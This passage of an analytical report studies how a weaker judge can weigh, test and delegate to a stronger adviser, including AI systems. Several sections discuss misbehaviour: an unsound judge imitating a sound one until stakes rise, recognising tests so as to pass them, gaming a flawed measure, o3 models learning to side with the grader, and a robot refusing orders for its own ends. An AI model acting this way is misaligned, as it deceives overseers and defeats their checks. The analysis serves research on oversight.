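Aybas and Callander show that a strong judge can sometimes get the option it prefers even with a larger bias, if the range of options is small enough. There may then be no option with an outcome as low as b. In that case the strong judge recommends the option with the lowest outcome, which is also the best one for the weak judge. The weak judge can't tell whether this has happened, and if it has, going further than the recommended option would make the outcome worse.

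They use the model to explain why a board may accept a chief executive's strategy unchanged while knowing that the strategy serves the executive's interests. Accepting it is reasonable if the directors know that the executive's bias is small enough. In the model, the strong judge's favourite outcome must at least be better for the weak judge than the status quo. If the directors aren't sure of that, the complexity that stops them from improving on the recommendation also makes it hard to tell whether they should accept it.

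## Estimating skill and trust from a record

To use these rules, a board needs estimates of its chief executive's skill and trustworthiness, and usually its only evidence is the executive's past advice. A long record can give a good estimate of skill, especially if the board later finds out which advice was right. It is much weaker evidence of trustworthiness, because an executive with bad values may have good reason to behave well for years.

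### When the right answers come out

If a judge has answered k of m questions correctly, the obvious estimate of its skill is k/m, and the obvious weight is the log-odds of k/m. Berend and Kontorovich study groups that learn their weights this way. But this method gives infinite weight to a judge with no mistakes on record. A judge with a skill of .99 has a 37% chance of answering 100 questions without a mistake, and one with a skill of .98 has a 13% chance, so a perfect record of that length doesn't justify ignoring everyone else.

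The remedy is to start with a prior, which is an opinion about how common each level of skill is before seeing the record. If the prior belongs to a standard family called beta distributions, the best weight is

w = ln( (α + k) / (β + m − k) )

α and β come from the prior and work like extra right and wrong answers added to the record. If every skill between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand, both are 1. A perfect record on 100 questions then gives a weight of 4.62, and a single mistake lowers it to 3.91. Berend and Kontorovich point out that without a prior, no rule is best for every combination of skills the judges might have.

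They also tried a cruder weight, k/m − ½, which never becomes infinite. In simulations with five experts whose skills ranged anywhere between 0 and 1, the plain log-odds weight needed about 60 questions per expert before it beat the cruder one. The weight with a prior beat both, however long the record was.

The more skilled the strong judge is, the more questions we need to measure its skill, because its mistakes are rarer. To estimate a judge's log-odds of being right to within 0.5, with 95% confidence, we need about 70 questions if the judge is right 70% of the time and about 1,550 if it is right 99% of the time.

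Errors in the weights often do little harm. *Stability of Weighted Majority Voting under Estimated Weights* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares voting with estimated accuracies to voting with the true ones. The paper calls the estimate "trust", a word that has a different meaning in this report. It assumes the estimates are unbiased, so that judges with an estimated accuracy of 70% are right 70% of the time on average. A group that uses such estimates is then right, on average, as often as the estimates predict.

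It would still do better if it knew the true figures. Suppose each judge's true accuracy lies within δ of the estimate p̂, and the group expects to be right with probability A. The loss from not knowing the true accuracies is at most

(1 − A) × [1 − the product over all judges of (1 − δ / (2(1 − p̂)))]

In the running example, if both estimates could be off by .05, this limit is 3.2 percentage points. The actual loss is zero, because the strong judge is more accurate than the weak one throughout those ranges, so its answer should be used whenever they disagree. In simulations, Bai and colleagues found that adding judges hardly changed the loss.

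Their numerical examples also suggest that overrating a judge does more harm than underrating it. This holds for our two judges when a wrong approval does a lot of damage. At a cost ratio of 10, requiring both approvals gains 15.0 units per 100 proposals. A board that estimates the strong judge's effective accuracy at above about .96 will let it decide alone and lose 9.4 units. A board that estimates it at below about .81 will approve nothing and score 0. Compared with requiring both approvals, overrating the strong judge therefore lowers the score by 24.4 units, while underrating it lowers the score by 15.0.

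### When nobody learns the right answers

A board that rejects a purchase usually never finds out what the purchase would have earned. Without known outcomes, the weak judge can only count how often the strong judge agrees with it. If their errors are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

p_W·p_S + (1 − p_W)(1 − p_S)

If the weak judge is right 70% of the time, the two judges agree 66% of the time when the strong judge's skill is 90%, and 69.6% of the time when it is 99%. Even a perfect judge would agree with the weak judge only when the weak judge is right, which is 70% of the time.

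Agreement rates fall in a narrow range even when skills differ widely. With an answer key, about 60 questions are enough to tell a skill of .90 from a skill of .99 with at most a 5% chance of error either way. With agreement alone, the same distinction takes about 1,800 comparisons, or about 480 if we accept a 20% chance of error.

The weak judge can work backwards from the agreement rate, a, to the strong judge's skill:

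p_S = (a + p_W − 1) / (2p_W − 1)

When the weak judge's skill is .70, any error in the agreement rate produces an error 2.5 times as large in the estimate of the strong judge's skill. The estimate also requires an accurate value for the weak judge's skill. An agreement rate of .696 implies a skill of .99 for the strong judge if the weak judge's skill is .70, but only .945 if it is .72.

A weak judge that skips this correction and treats agreement as accuracy will never defer. Its own known accuracy is 70%, and in the long run the strong judge can't agree with it more often than that, so the strong judge never appears more accurate.

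If the agreement rate stays above 70%, the judges' errors can't be independent. They may have learned the same mistakes, or the strong judge may be giving the answers it expects the weak judge to give. If it predicted those answers perfectly, it would agree with the weak judge 100% of the time but be right only 70% of the time, as often as the weak judge is.

### Imperfect judges of experts

*Who Reviews The Reviewers?* (Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei, 2025) studies a judge that doesn't vote and only sets the weights of the experts who do. The idea comes from academic conferences, which appoint senior researchers to weigh the reports of reviewers whose quality nobody knows exactly. The judge estimates each expert's skill as the rate at which the two agree, then sets the expert's weight to the log-odds of that estimate.

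If the judge's skill is p_j and the expert's is p_e, the formula for agreement becomes

estimate − ½ = 2(p_j − ½)(p_e − ½)

An imperfect judge moves every estimate towards one half. But as long as the judge is right more than half the time, the experts stay in the correct order, and no good expert gets a negative weight.

A weak judge can set weights that work almost as well as the best possible ones. Abramowitz and Mattei (2022), in *Distributed Weighting of Experts*, give an example with five experts whose skills are .6, .6, .6, .7 and .9. The best rule lets the last expert decide alone and is right 90% of the time, while equal votes are right 82% of the time. A judge with a skill of .6 gives the best expert too little weight, so the other four win if they all disagree with that expert. This happens in about 3% of cases, and the group is still right 89.8% of the time. The judge would need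 a skill above .962, higher than any expert's, to arrive at the best rule.

Abramowitz and Mattei also prove that several imperfect judges can jointly produce the best weights if the geometric mean of their estimates of each expert's odds is correct. They accept that this condition may be unrealistic. It fails when the judges rate experts by how often the experts agree with them. Judges who are better than a coin flip but less than perfect will then all underrate every good expert, and averaging can't remove an error they all make in the same direction. In simulations by Abramowitz and colleagues, five experts with skills between .5 and 1 were right 89.7% of the time with equal votes, 93.6% with one judge setting the weights, and 93.7% with ten judges.

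A judge that is wrong more often than right does harm, because it gives good experts negative weights and bad experts positive ones. Even a competent judge can make the group less accurate overall if it has to give up its own vote. Abramowitz and colleagues picked one person at random from a group of 5 or 11 to act as judge. When skills were spread evenly between some minimum and 1, this almost always made the group less accurate than a simple majority vote of everyone. The exception was when the minimum was one half, which guaranteed a competent judge. A single judge helped when skills clustered around a middling average or when high skill was rare.

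The model assumes that the judge knows the exact agreement rates. A judge with a skill of .6 should agree with an expert of skill .90 on 58% of questions and with an expert of skill .99 on 59.8%. Over 100 questions, chance typically moves each rate by about five percentage points, so this judge could easily rank the weaker expert higher.

### Averaging, choosing and weighting

When the judges estimate a quantity, someone unsure of the right weights can average the two estimates, choose the one that seems better, or use a best guess at the weights. In 2009, Jack Soll and Richard Larrick compared averaging and choosing using their PAR model, named for its three inputs: the probability of detecting who is better, the difference in ability, and the redundancy of the two people's information.

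Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, summarise the result that averaging two people's estimates usually does better than choosing one, but choosing does better when one person is much more accurate and this is easy to see. Choosing has a further advantage if the two share a bias. In Soll and Larrick's experiments, people chose one estimate about half the time and averaged about a fifth of the time. Otherwise they used some other weighting, so Bednarik and Schultze added that option to the comparison.

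They assume independent errors and no bias. If the weak judge's weight is w and the best weight is w*, the variance of the combined error exceeds its minimum by

(σ_W² + σ_S²)(w − w*)²

The best method therefore sets w closest to w*. Averaging sets w to .5, and choosing the strong judge sets it to 0. Choosing the strong judge is better than averaging if w* is below .25, which means that the weak judge's error variance is more than three times the strong judge's. Bednarik and Schultze find the same threshold.

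In the valuation example, the weak judge is typically off by $10 million and the strong judge by $2 million. Suppose the weak judge combines the two estimates and knows its own accuracy, but may be mistaken about the strong judge's. The table shows the typical error of the combined estimate in millions of dollars.

| What the weak judge believes the strong judge's typical error is | Weighting | Choosing | Averaging |
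|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1.96 | 2.00 | 5.10 |
| 5 | 2.56 | 2.00 | 5.10 |
| 8 | 4.09 | 2.00 | 5.10 |
| 12 | 5.96 | 10.00 | 5.10 |
| 20 | 8.01 | 10.00 | 5.10 |

Choosing does best when the weak judge knows the strong judge is better but underestimates by how much. If the weak judge thinks it is better than the strong judge, choosing is the worst option and averaging is the safest. Bednarik and Schultze conclude that weighting beats choosing in most situations, and that it beats averaging unless the difference in ability is small or hard to detect. Estimated weights tend to do badly when there are many forecasters, but with two judges there is only one number to estimate.

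The accuracy of the estimate matters even less when the board distrusts the strong judge. If the strong judge may also have an unknown bias of about $5 million, the weak judge's best weight is 22%. By the formula above, any weight between zero and 45% gives a smaller error than following the strong judge alone. The board therefore needs only a rough estimate of the executive's likely bias, as long as the executive doesn't adjust the valuation to offset the weight.

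People may weight estimates poorly even when they know how accurate each source has been. Soll and Mannes (2011), in *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, found that people often ignored advice when they revised their own estimates but averaged when they combined two other people's, even though both groups had the same feedback about past accuracy. A board could therefore ask someone who made neither valuation to combine them.

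### Why a good record may not raise trust

Good advice in the past is evidence of sound values only if an unsound judge would have been less likely to give it. By Bayes' theorem, a record multiplies the odds that the judge is sound by

(probability of this record if sound) / (probability of this record if unsound)

One kind of unsound judge always lies. It is dangerous on the first few decisions and easy to identify afterwards. If skill is .99, a sound judge is 99 times as likely as this one to give a right answer, so a single answer that proves right raises trust from .90 to .999, and one that proves wrong lowers it to about .08. Even without known outcomes, about fifteen comparisons with the weak judge would usually reveal a constant liar, because the two would agree only 30% of the time.

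An unsound judge that imitates a sound one until the stakes are high is much harder to identify. Until then, it gives the same answers a sound judge would, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Trust should stay at .90 after ten right answers or ten thousand, although the same record is still good evidence of skill.

Suppose an executive has been right on 990 of 1,000 small decisions. The formula for learned weights gives a weight of 4.50. If an unsound executive would lie about a large purchase, the right weight for advice on that purchase is still 2.11. At a cost ratio of 10, a board that used the learned weight would let the executive decide alone, even though it should require both approvals.

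Often we won't know how patient an unsound judge would be. If half of all unsound judges would give themselves away early and the other half would wait, a long clean record rules out only the first half. Trust then rises from .90 towards a limit of .90/(.90 + .05), or about .947. The same caution applies to the low cheating rates of some AI models on ordinary tasks.

Sobel's theory of advisers who build a reputation and may later exploit it also explains why long relationships can work without binding contracts. People can show that they are reliable only through their actions, so they have an incentive to keep giving accurate advice.

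*Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends the theory to people whose private information is imperfect, such as company insiders and financial gurus who can profit by misleading investors. Honest advisers are sometimes wrong, so a false report doesn't prove that its author lied. An opportunist can therefore manipulate prices repeatedly without ever being fully found out.

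A judge's lies are easier to tell from its honest mistakes when it is more skilled, provided that somebody eventually learns the truth. Suppose an unsound judge lies in one case out of five and our initial trust in the judge is .90. If its skill is .70, one wrong answer lowers trust only to .88, and two right answers restore it. If its skill is .99, one wrong answer lowers trust to .30, and restoring it takes fourteen right answers. We could identify a judge that always lied at the same rate from a long enough record, but an opportunist can go back to telling the truth while its reputation recovers.

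An adviser's reputation can depend more on what they recommend than on whether they were right. In Morris's model, a bad adviser always wants the same thing, such as a larger investment. Whenever the advice carries any information, recommending a larger investment lowers the adviser's reputation even if the advice proves correct, and advising against one raises it even if the advice proves wrong.

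Morris finds that judging advisers on their record makes a bad adviser's advice less biased and helps the decision maker identify a bad adviser, but can also discourage a good adviser from being sincere. Any of these three effects can be the largest. A board that grows more suspicious with every recommendation to buy may therefore miss good purchases that a loyal executive was afraid to propose.

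### When a record does reveal motives

A record is informative about trust if it includes cases in which an unsound judge would probably have revealed itself. Let q be the chance that it would do so in any one case, and suppose a sound judge never looks unsound by accident. If q is 1%, about 240 cases with no sign of unsoundness raise trust from .90 to .99. If q is 0.1%, the same increase takes about 2,400 cases. If q is zero, trust stays at .90 however many such cases there are.

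One way to raise q is to test the judge with decisions that look important but whose right answers we already know. If an unsound judge would lie about every important decision and can't recognise the tests, a single right answer raises q from .90 to .999. If an unsound judge would recognise nine tests out of ten and answer those correctly, one right answer raises q only to .91, and it takes about 23 to reach .99. A judge that recognises every test will pass them all, whatever its values. Tests that a strong judge can't recognise may be hard to design, because it is likely to be better than the weak judge at spotting anything artificial.

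Another way is to raise the stakes gradually, so that an unsound judge never has much more to gain by waiting. Suppose a lie ends the relationship and gains the judge an amount proportional to the size of the decision. Each decision is g times as large as the one before, and the unsound judge values a gain on the next decision at a fraction δ of the same gain now. It will wait if gδ is greater than 1 and lie immediately if gδ is less than 1.

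At δ = .8, a judge will therefore lie on the first small decision if the stakes grow by less than 25% each time. At that rate, it takes more than 30 decisions to go from a $1 million purchase to a $1 billion one. A board that jumps from small purchases to a very large one gives an unsound executive a strong reason to wait and lie on the large one. This method works only on impatient judges, because one with a δ close to 1 would wait even if the stakes grew very slowly.

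In *Starting small to communicate*, Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020) find a similar pattern in a model with the roles reversed. The decision maker's motives are uncertain, and an informed adviser chooses whether to keep telling the truth. When the possible conflict of interest is large and the decision maker's initial reputation is poor, the best arrangement for both sides starts with small stakes and increases them over time.

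The stakes grow at a rate that leaves a biased decision maker indifferent between acting on the bias now and waiting. Because biased decision makers sometimes act on their bias, each decision made without bias improves the decision maker's reputation. The adviser would stop telling the truth later if this reputation grew more slowly. For it to grow faster, a biased decision maker would have to act on the bias more often now, which would already give the adviser reason to withhold the truth. When the possible conflict is larger, the first decisions should be smaller and the stakes should grow faster afterwards.

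## Dividing the questions instead of the weight

A board can let its chief executive run the daily business alone and keep decisions about acquisitions for itself. Each side then has full power over some questions and none over others, so nobody has to decide how much weight each side's judgment gets. The board still has to decide which questions to hand over. It can sort them by kind, or it can set the goals and let the executive work out how to reach them.

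### Trusting someone with every decision

The extreme case is to hand over every decision. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) ask when you should prefer letting an expert decide for you, whatever the options, to acting on your own present opinions. They assume the expert's opinions would serve your goals, so you only have to worry about the expert's beliefs.

They prove that you should prefer this exactly when you totally trust the expert. Total trust means that if you learned only that the expert's estimate of a quantity, such as the value of a firm, was at or above some threshold, your own estimate would then be at or above it too. This has to hold for every quantity and every threshold.

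You can totally trust an expert and still hold different opinions. The blog post *local trust* describes a forecaster who is always 0%, 25%, 75% or 100% sure that it will rain. Your own estimate is 40%. If you learned the forecaster was exactly 75% sure, you would be only 70% sure, because you think such forecasts are a little overconfident. If you learned the forecaster was at least 75% sure, you would be 75% sure, because this includes the times when the forecaster is certain and right.

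You wouldn't buy a $72 ticket that pays $100 if it rains, but the forecaster would whenever they were at least 75% sure of rain. By your estimate, the purchase loses $2 on average when the forecaster is 75% sure and gains $28 when the forecaster is certain. The example's numbers imply that the first case is five times as common, so the forecaster's purchases gain $3 on average. Letting the forecaster decide is therefore better than not buying, even though you disagree with the 75% forecast. You would do better still by hearing the forecast first and buying only when the forecaster is certain.

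In this example, you trust the forecaster only about rain. Dorst and colleagues' proof covers experts whom you trust on every subject. For a single subject, they say that being willing to delegate implies total trust, but they only conjecture the converse.

### Why different values rule out handing over everything

An executive who wants to enrich a friend may know exactly what the friend's firm is worth. The directors could fully trust the executive's beliefs and still have good reason not to let the executive buy the firm.

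Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, therefore add values to the problem. In our terms, they consider every combination of beliefs and values the strong judge might have. The weak judge should hand over every decision only if the two judges would agree whichever combination it learned the strong judge had. Agreement here means that the strong judge shares every strict preference the weak judge would then have between options.

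The theorem assumes that both judges face the same decisions, that there are finitely many possible situations, and that each judge picks whatever it expects to be best by its own values. It has four further premises:

- The strong judge is certain of its own beliefs and values.
- For any two options and any event, there is a third option that amounts to the first if the event happens and the second if it doesn't.
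- If the strong judge is indifferent between two options, there is some chance that it will pick either one.
- There are two outcomes, one of which the weak judge prefers, that some option would guarantee whatever happens.

The theorem is so strict because of its second premise. Suppose one possible version of the strong judge would pick an option the weak judge considers worse. We can then construct a decision where the choice makes a difference only if the strong judge is that version. Handing over this decision can only do harm, so one disagreement with one unlikely version rules out handing over every decision.

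In the running example, the unsound version disagrees with the weak judge about everything, so no level of trust below 1 is enough. Higher trust only means harmful decisions are rarer. If half the proposals are good, the strong judge never makes a mistake, and trust is .999, then letting the strong judge approve proposals alone is worse than rejecting them all only when the cost ratio is above 999.

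Few people need to hand over every conceivable decision. Herrmann and colleagues use the theorem mainly to contrast handing over all decisions with handing over particular kinds, which can be rational even when the judges' values differ considerably.

### Which decisions to hand over

In Herrmann and colleagues' first example, an owner can open a box, or leave it closed and get nothing. The box is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8. The average is 2, so an owner who decides alone will always open it.

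An expert can rule out one of the two values that aren't in the box. But the expert is biased, and is equally likely to value opening the box at 4 more or 3 less than the owner does. The table shows what the expert does after ruling out each value.

| Value ruled out | Average of the other two | No bias | Bias of +4 | Bias of −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 5.5 | opens | opens | opens |
| 3 | 1.5 | opens | opens | leaves closed |
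| 8 | −1 | leaves closed | opens | leaves closed |
| Owner's average payoff | | 2.33 | 2.00 | 1.83 |

Without a bias, the expert would earn the owner 2.33, so the expert's knowledge is worth .33. The two biases reduce this to 1.92 on average, a loss of .42. The owner should therefore decide alone. (Herrmann and colleagues reach the same verdict, though the score they print for the expert omits two of the gains listed in their own table.)

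A smaller bias does no harm if it is less than 1 upwards or 1.5 downwards, because the expert then makes the same choices as an unbiased one. If we multiply the contents of the box by ten, the averages become 55, 15 and −10, and the original biases of +4 and −3 no longer change any choice. The expert then earns the owner 23.3, compared with 20 for the owner alone. So the owner should keep control of the small box but hand over the large one. This would be bad advice for a board whose executive's bias grows with the size of the purchase.

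Herrmann and colleagues also consider reach, their term for the decisions a judge can face. In another example, an owner has access to three boxes with average contents of 2, 0 and −1.67. The owner leaves the third closed and earns .67 per box on average. An expert with the same beliefs and values also has access to two better boxes, worth 2.5 and 5 on average, and earns 1.90 per box. The owner would gain from delegating even if the expert kept as much as 1.23 per box. Reach can also make delegation more dangerous, since an executive who can negotiate mergers that the directors couldn't may find the company's worst deal as well as its best.

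*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists features of a task that affect how safely it can be delegated, including how easily the delegator can check the result. In the running example, suppose a test catches 90% of the bad proposals that the strong judge approves and never rejects a good one. If the test's errors are independent of the weak judge's, the strong judge can decide alone up to a cost ratio of about 35, compared with 3.5 without the test.

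Another feature is whether the decision can be reversed. If the company could recover four-fifths of the loss from a bad purchase by reselling the firm, a cost ratio of 10 would fall to 2, and the executive could decide alone. Tomašev and colleagues also distinguish tasks with objective standards of success from tasks that depend on taste, such as designing a logo. For tasks that depend on taste, they would have a person specify what counts as good.

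Someone also has to sort the decisions, and an executive may be able to disguise an acquisition as a routine partnership. At a cost ratio of 10, acquisitions that both judges must approve gain 15.0 units per 100 proposals. Acquisitions would lose money overall if an unsound executive could avoid the directors' veto on more than about 43% of them by getting them treated as ordinary business. The board should do the sorting itself, using features that are hard to disguise, such as the amount of money involved.

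### Choosing the ends and predicting the means

Many decisions involve both values and facts. Whether a new tax is good for the country depends on what the country wants and on what the tax would do. The philosopher Thomas Christiano has proposed that citizens choose the aims of their society, while experts and officials work out how to achieve them. Under a similar division, the weak judge would decide the part that depends on sound values, and the strong judge would decide the part that depends on skill.

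But an expert who chooses the means can still pursue private ends. In *Futarchy*, a short manifesto for a form of government he calls by that name, the economist Robin Hanson writes that experts in power might do what is good for themselves and would soon stop being the relevant experts. An official advisory role would cause similar problems.

Hanson's solution is to "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare and oversee its measurement. Speculators would bet on how each proposed policy would affect it, and a policy would become law when their bets clearly implied that it would raise welfare. Hanson said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that this changes how democracy gathers information but not how it judges values.

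*Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (Hanson, 2007) explains how the markets would work. Measured welfare is a number between 0 and 1, and traders buy and sell an asset that will pay that number in dollars. Trades in the first market are void if the government doesn't adopt the policy, and trades in the second are void if it does. If the asset costs 62 cents in the first market and 58 cents in the second, traders expect the policy to raise welfare by 0.04.

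A trader who thinks welfare under the policy would be only .55 can sell the asset for 62 cents and expect to gain 7 cents if the policy goes ahead. Traders therefore have a reason to correct a price they think is wrong, whatever their values. Hanson also cites evidence that such markets predict well. Betting markets were closer than major opinion polls to the results of US presidential elections in 451 of 596 comparisons. Markets also beat Hewlett-Packard's official printer sales forecasts six times out of eight.

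Hanson suggests that companies try the idea first. Traders could buy and sell a company's shares on the condition that the chief executive leaves by the end of the quarter. If those shares clearly traded for more than shares sold on the condition that the executive stays, the board would have to dismiss the executive. The directors wouldn't need to understand the business as long as enough traders did.

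### Whether predictors can steer the decision

People who profit from a policy could try to make it look better by buying the asset that pays if the government adopts it. If informed traders believe this asset is worth 58 cents and will sell up to 500 million units at any price above that, pushing the price to 62 cents would cost a manipulator at most about $20 million. This would be worthwhile for a company that expected the policy to earn it $50 million.

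Hanson replies that other traders together have far more money than any manipulator. If they can predict which way a manipulator will push the price, they will trade the other way, so manipulators can add noise but can't bias prices on average. The money manipulators lose also attracts better-informed traders, which may make prices more accurate. Hanson cites laboratory experiments that support this.

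It may be cheaper to block a good policy than to pass a bad one. To block a policy, someone can sell the asset that pays if the government adopts it, until the asset's price is too low for the policy to pass. If this works, the government rejects the policy and the trades are void, so the manipulator loses nothing. Hanson accepts that people who wrongly hold down the estimate for an unpopular proposal might never be punished. But others could still bet on the proposal before the deadline, and its supporters could try it on a smaller scale first.

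These replies depend on having many informed traders with different interests. If only one strong judge understands the policy, or if all the skilled traders are copies of one AI system, nobody else can tell when the bets are misleading. A market may be a good way to combine the knowledge of many strong judges, but if there is only one, that judge still has to be trusted.

### When the stated goals are wrong

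The economist Tyler Cowen has objected that values and beliefs are not easy to separate. People who say they want a new road may really want shorter journeys, and may be wrong that the road would shorten them. If representatives put the road itself into the welfare measure, the markets will recommend building it even if it makes journeys longer. Hanson suggests that courts could forbid such measures, or that voters might treat them as a scandal. If neither safeguard worked, the system would at worst work much like an ordinary democracy.

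A sincere measure can also leave something out. Hanson proposes starting with a simple one, such as gross domestic product, and improving it by comparing how different versions would judge real and imagined choices. The measure could include things that are hard to quantify, such as the beauty of city centres, which independent commissions could rank. But choosing between versions takes some skill, because someone who doesn't understand a policy's side effects may not think to include them.

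Speculators would also favour policies that raise measured welfare without raising real welfare. Hanson thinks this problem is often manageable, as it is for companies that reward staff for measured performance. A simple calculation gives this view some support. If the real effects of 100 policies follow a bell curve, and independent measurement errors are spread just as widely, the policy that looks best will on average have a real effect about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, compared with about 2.5 for the policy that is really best. Choosing by the faulty measure therefore still gets about 70% of the possible gain, although half of the apparent gain is error.

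This calculation assumes that nobody is looking for policies with large errors. A strong judge that knows what the measure leaves out can propose policies that score well on the measure because they damage those things. More skill would then make the outcome worse, even if every prediction about the measure were correct.

Hanson proposes a second market as a remedy for mistaken goals. A policy would be vetoed if prices in this market clearly indicated that it would reduce welfare as representatives will define welfare a year later. Anyone who noticed that the current definition ignored pollution, for example, could bet that the representatives would soon correct it.

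The veto helps only if the representatives recognise the mistake within the year. A strong judge could also try to influence what the representatives want. Hanson would therefore not let the markets approve policies that substantially change how the country measures welfare, and would be wary of policies that change the political process that defines welfare. But this line is hard to draw, because a policy on schools or newspapers could change what voters value without mentioning the welfare measure.

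### Learning the goals from orders

The strong judge could infer the weak judge's goals from its requests instead of asking it to write them down. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that does this with its owner's orders. The owner knows what they want but sometimes gives the wrong order, though serious mistakes are less likely than minor ones. The robot doesn't know the owner's goals at first, but it is designed to pursue them.

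The robot can obey each order, or it can estimate the owner's goals from all the orders so far and do what seems best. Milli and colleagues prove that, with the best estimate, the second policy never does worse on average than blind obedience. The two policies are the same only if the owner never makes mistakes. Over time, the robot learns to follow only the orders that are right.

Inferring the owner's goal from several orders works for the same reason that a jury can be more accurate than its members. Suppose the owner has one of two equally likely goals, and each order independently has a 70% chance of fitting the true one. A robot that obeys each order serves the true goal 70% of the time. A robot that follows whichever goal fits most of the orders so far serves the true goal 78.4% of the time after three orders and 92.2% after eleven. But if the owner makes the same mistake every time,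 the robot will learn the mistake as if it were a goal.

The proof also assumes that the robot's model of the owner is right. In the simulations by Milli and colleagues, the owner cared about ten features of each action. Robots whose models left out some of these features obeyed too little, and could do worse than a robot that obeyed every order. For example, a robot whose model includes the owner's preference for speed but not for quiet may treat an order to take a slow, quiet route as a mistake.

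A robot can be unable to follow certain orders because of how it models its owner's preferences. If it assumes its owner wants either as much heat as possible or as little as possible, no evidence will make it choose a medium setting. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than blindly obedient robots. Milli and colleagues therefore advise giving a robot's model too many features rather than too few.

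They also found a way for a robot to detect that its model is wrong. The robot obeys its first ten orders whatever they are, and checks whether it would have followed each one if that were the only order it had ever received. With a good model and a suitable method of estimating goals, the answer should nearly always be yes. If it is often no, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. In the simulations, this check improved the results of robots whose models were missing features and did not harm the others.

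Later work makes it less safe to assume that a system will learn its developers' goals. The versions of OpenAI's o3 that Højmark and colleagues tested increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Those models learned from scores rather than orders, but the same problem could arise whenever a system can learn to please the source of its feedback.

Tomašev and colleagues warn that AI agents may also be too obedient to challenge a request, because they tend to flatter users and follow instructions. A misunderstanding can then spread as one agent passes work to another. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to recognise when a request is ambiguous enough that they should question it or ask a person to confirm it. Asking leaves the decision with the weak judge, but it helps only if the judge can give a better answer the second time.

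Milli and colleagues assume that the robot shares its owner's goals, but we don't know whether the strong judge shares ours. In the example with two goals, suppose an unsound robot serves the wrong goal whenever it may disobey and has identified the right one. At a trust of .90, a robot that may disobey after eleven orders serves the right goal 83.7% of the time, compared with 70% for one that must obey. In this case, the owner should allow disobedience if trust is above about .74. After only one order, the robot knows no more about the goal than the order reveals, so letting it disobey gains nothing.

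The owner also can't easily judge a refusal. A sound robot that has learned the goal will refuse the 30% of orders that are mistakes, and each of those refusals may look wrong to the owner who gave the order. An unsound robot could refuse at the same rate and include a few refusals that serve its own ends. So the owner should first allow disobedience on decisions where the owner can later see who was right and a bad refusal is easy to undo.
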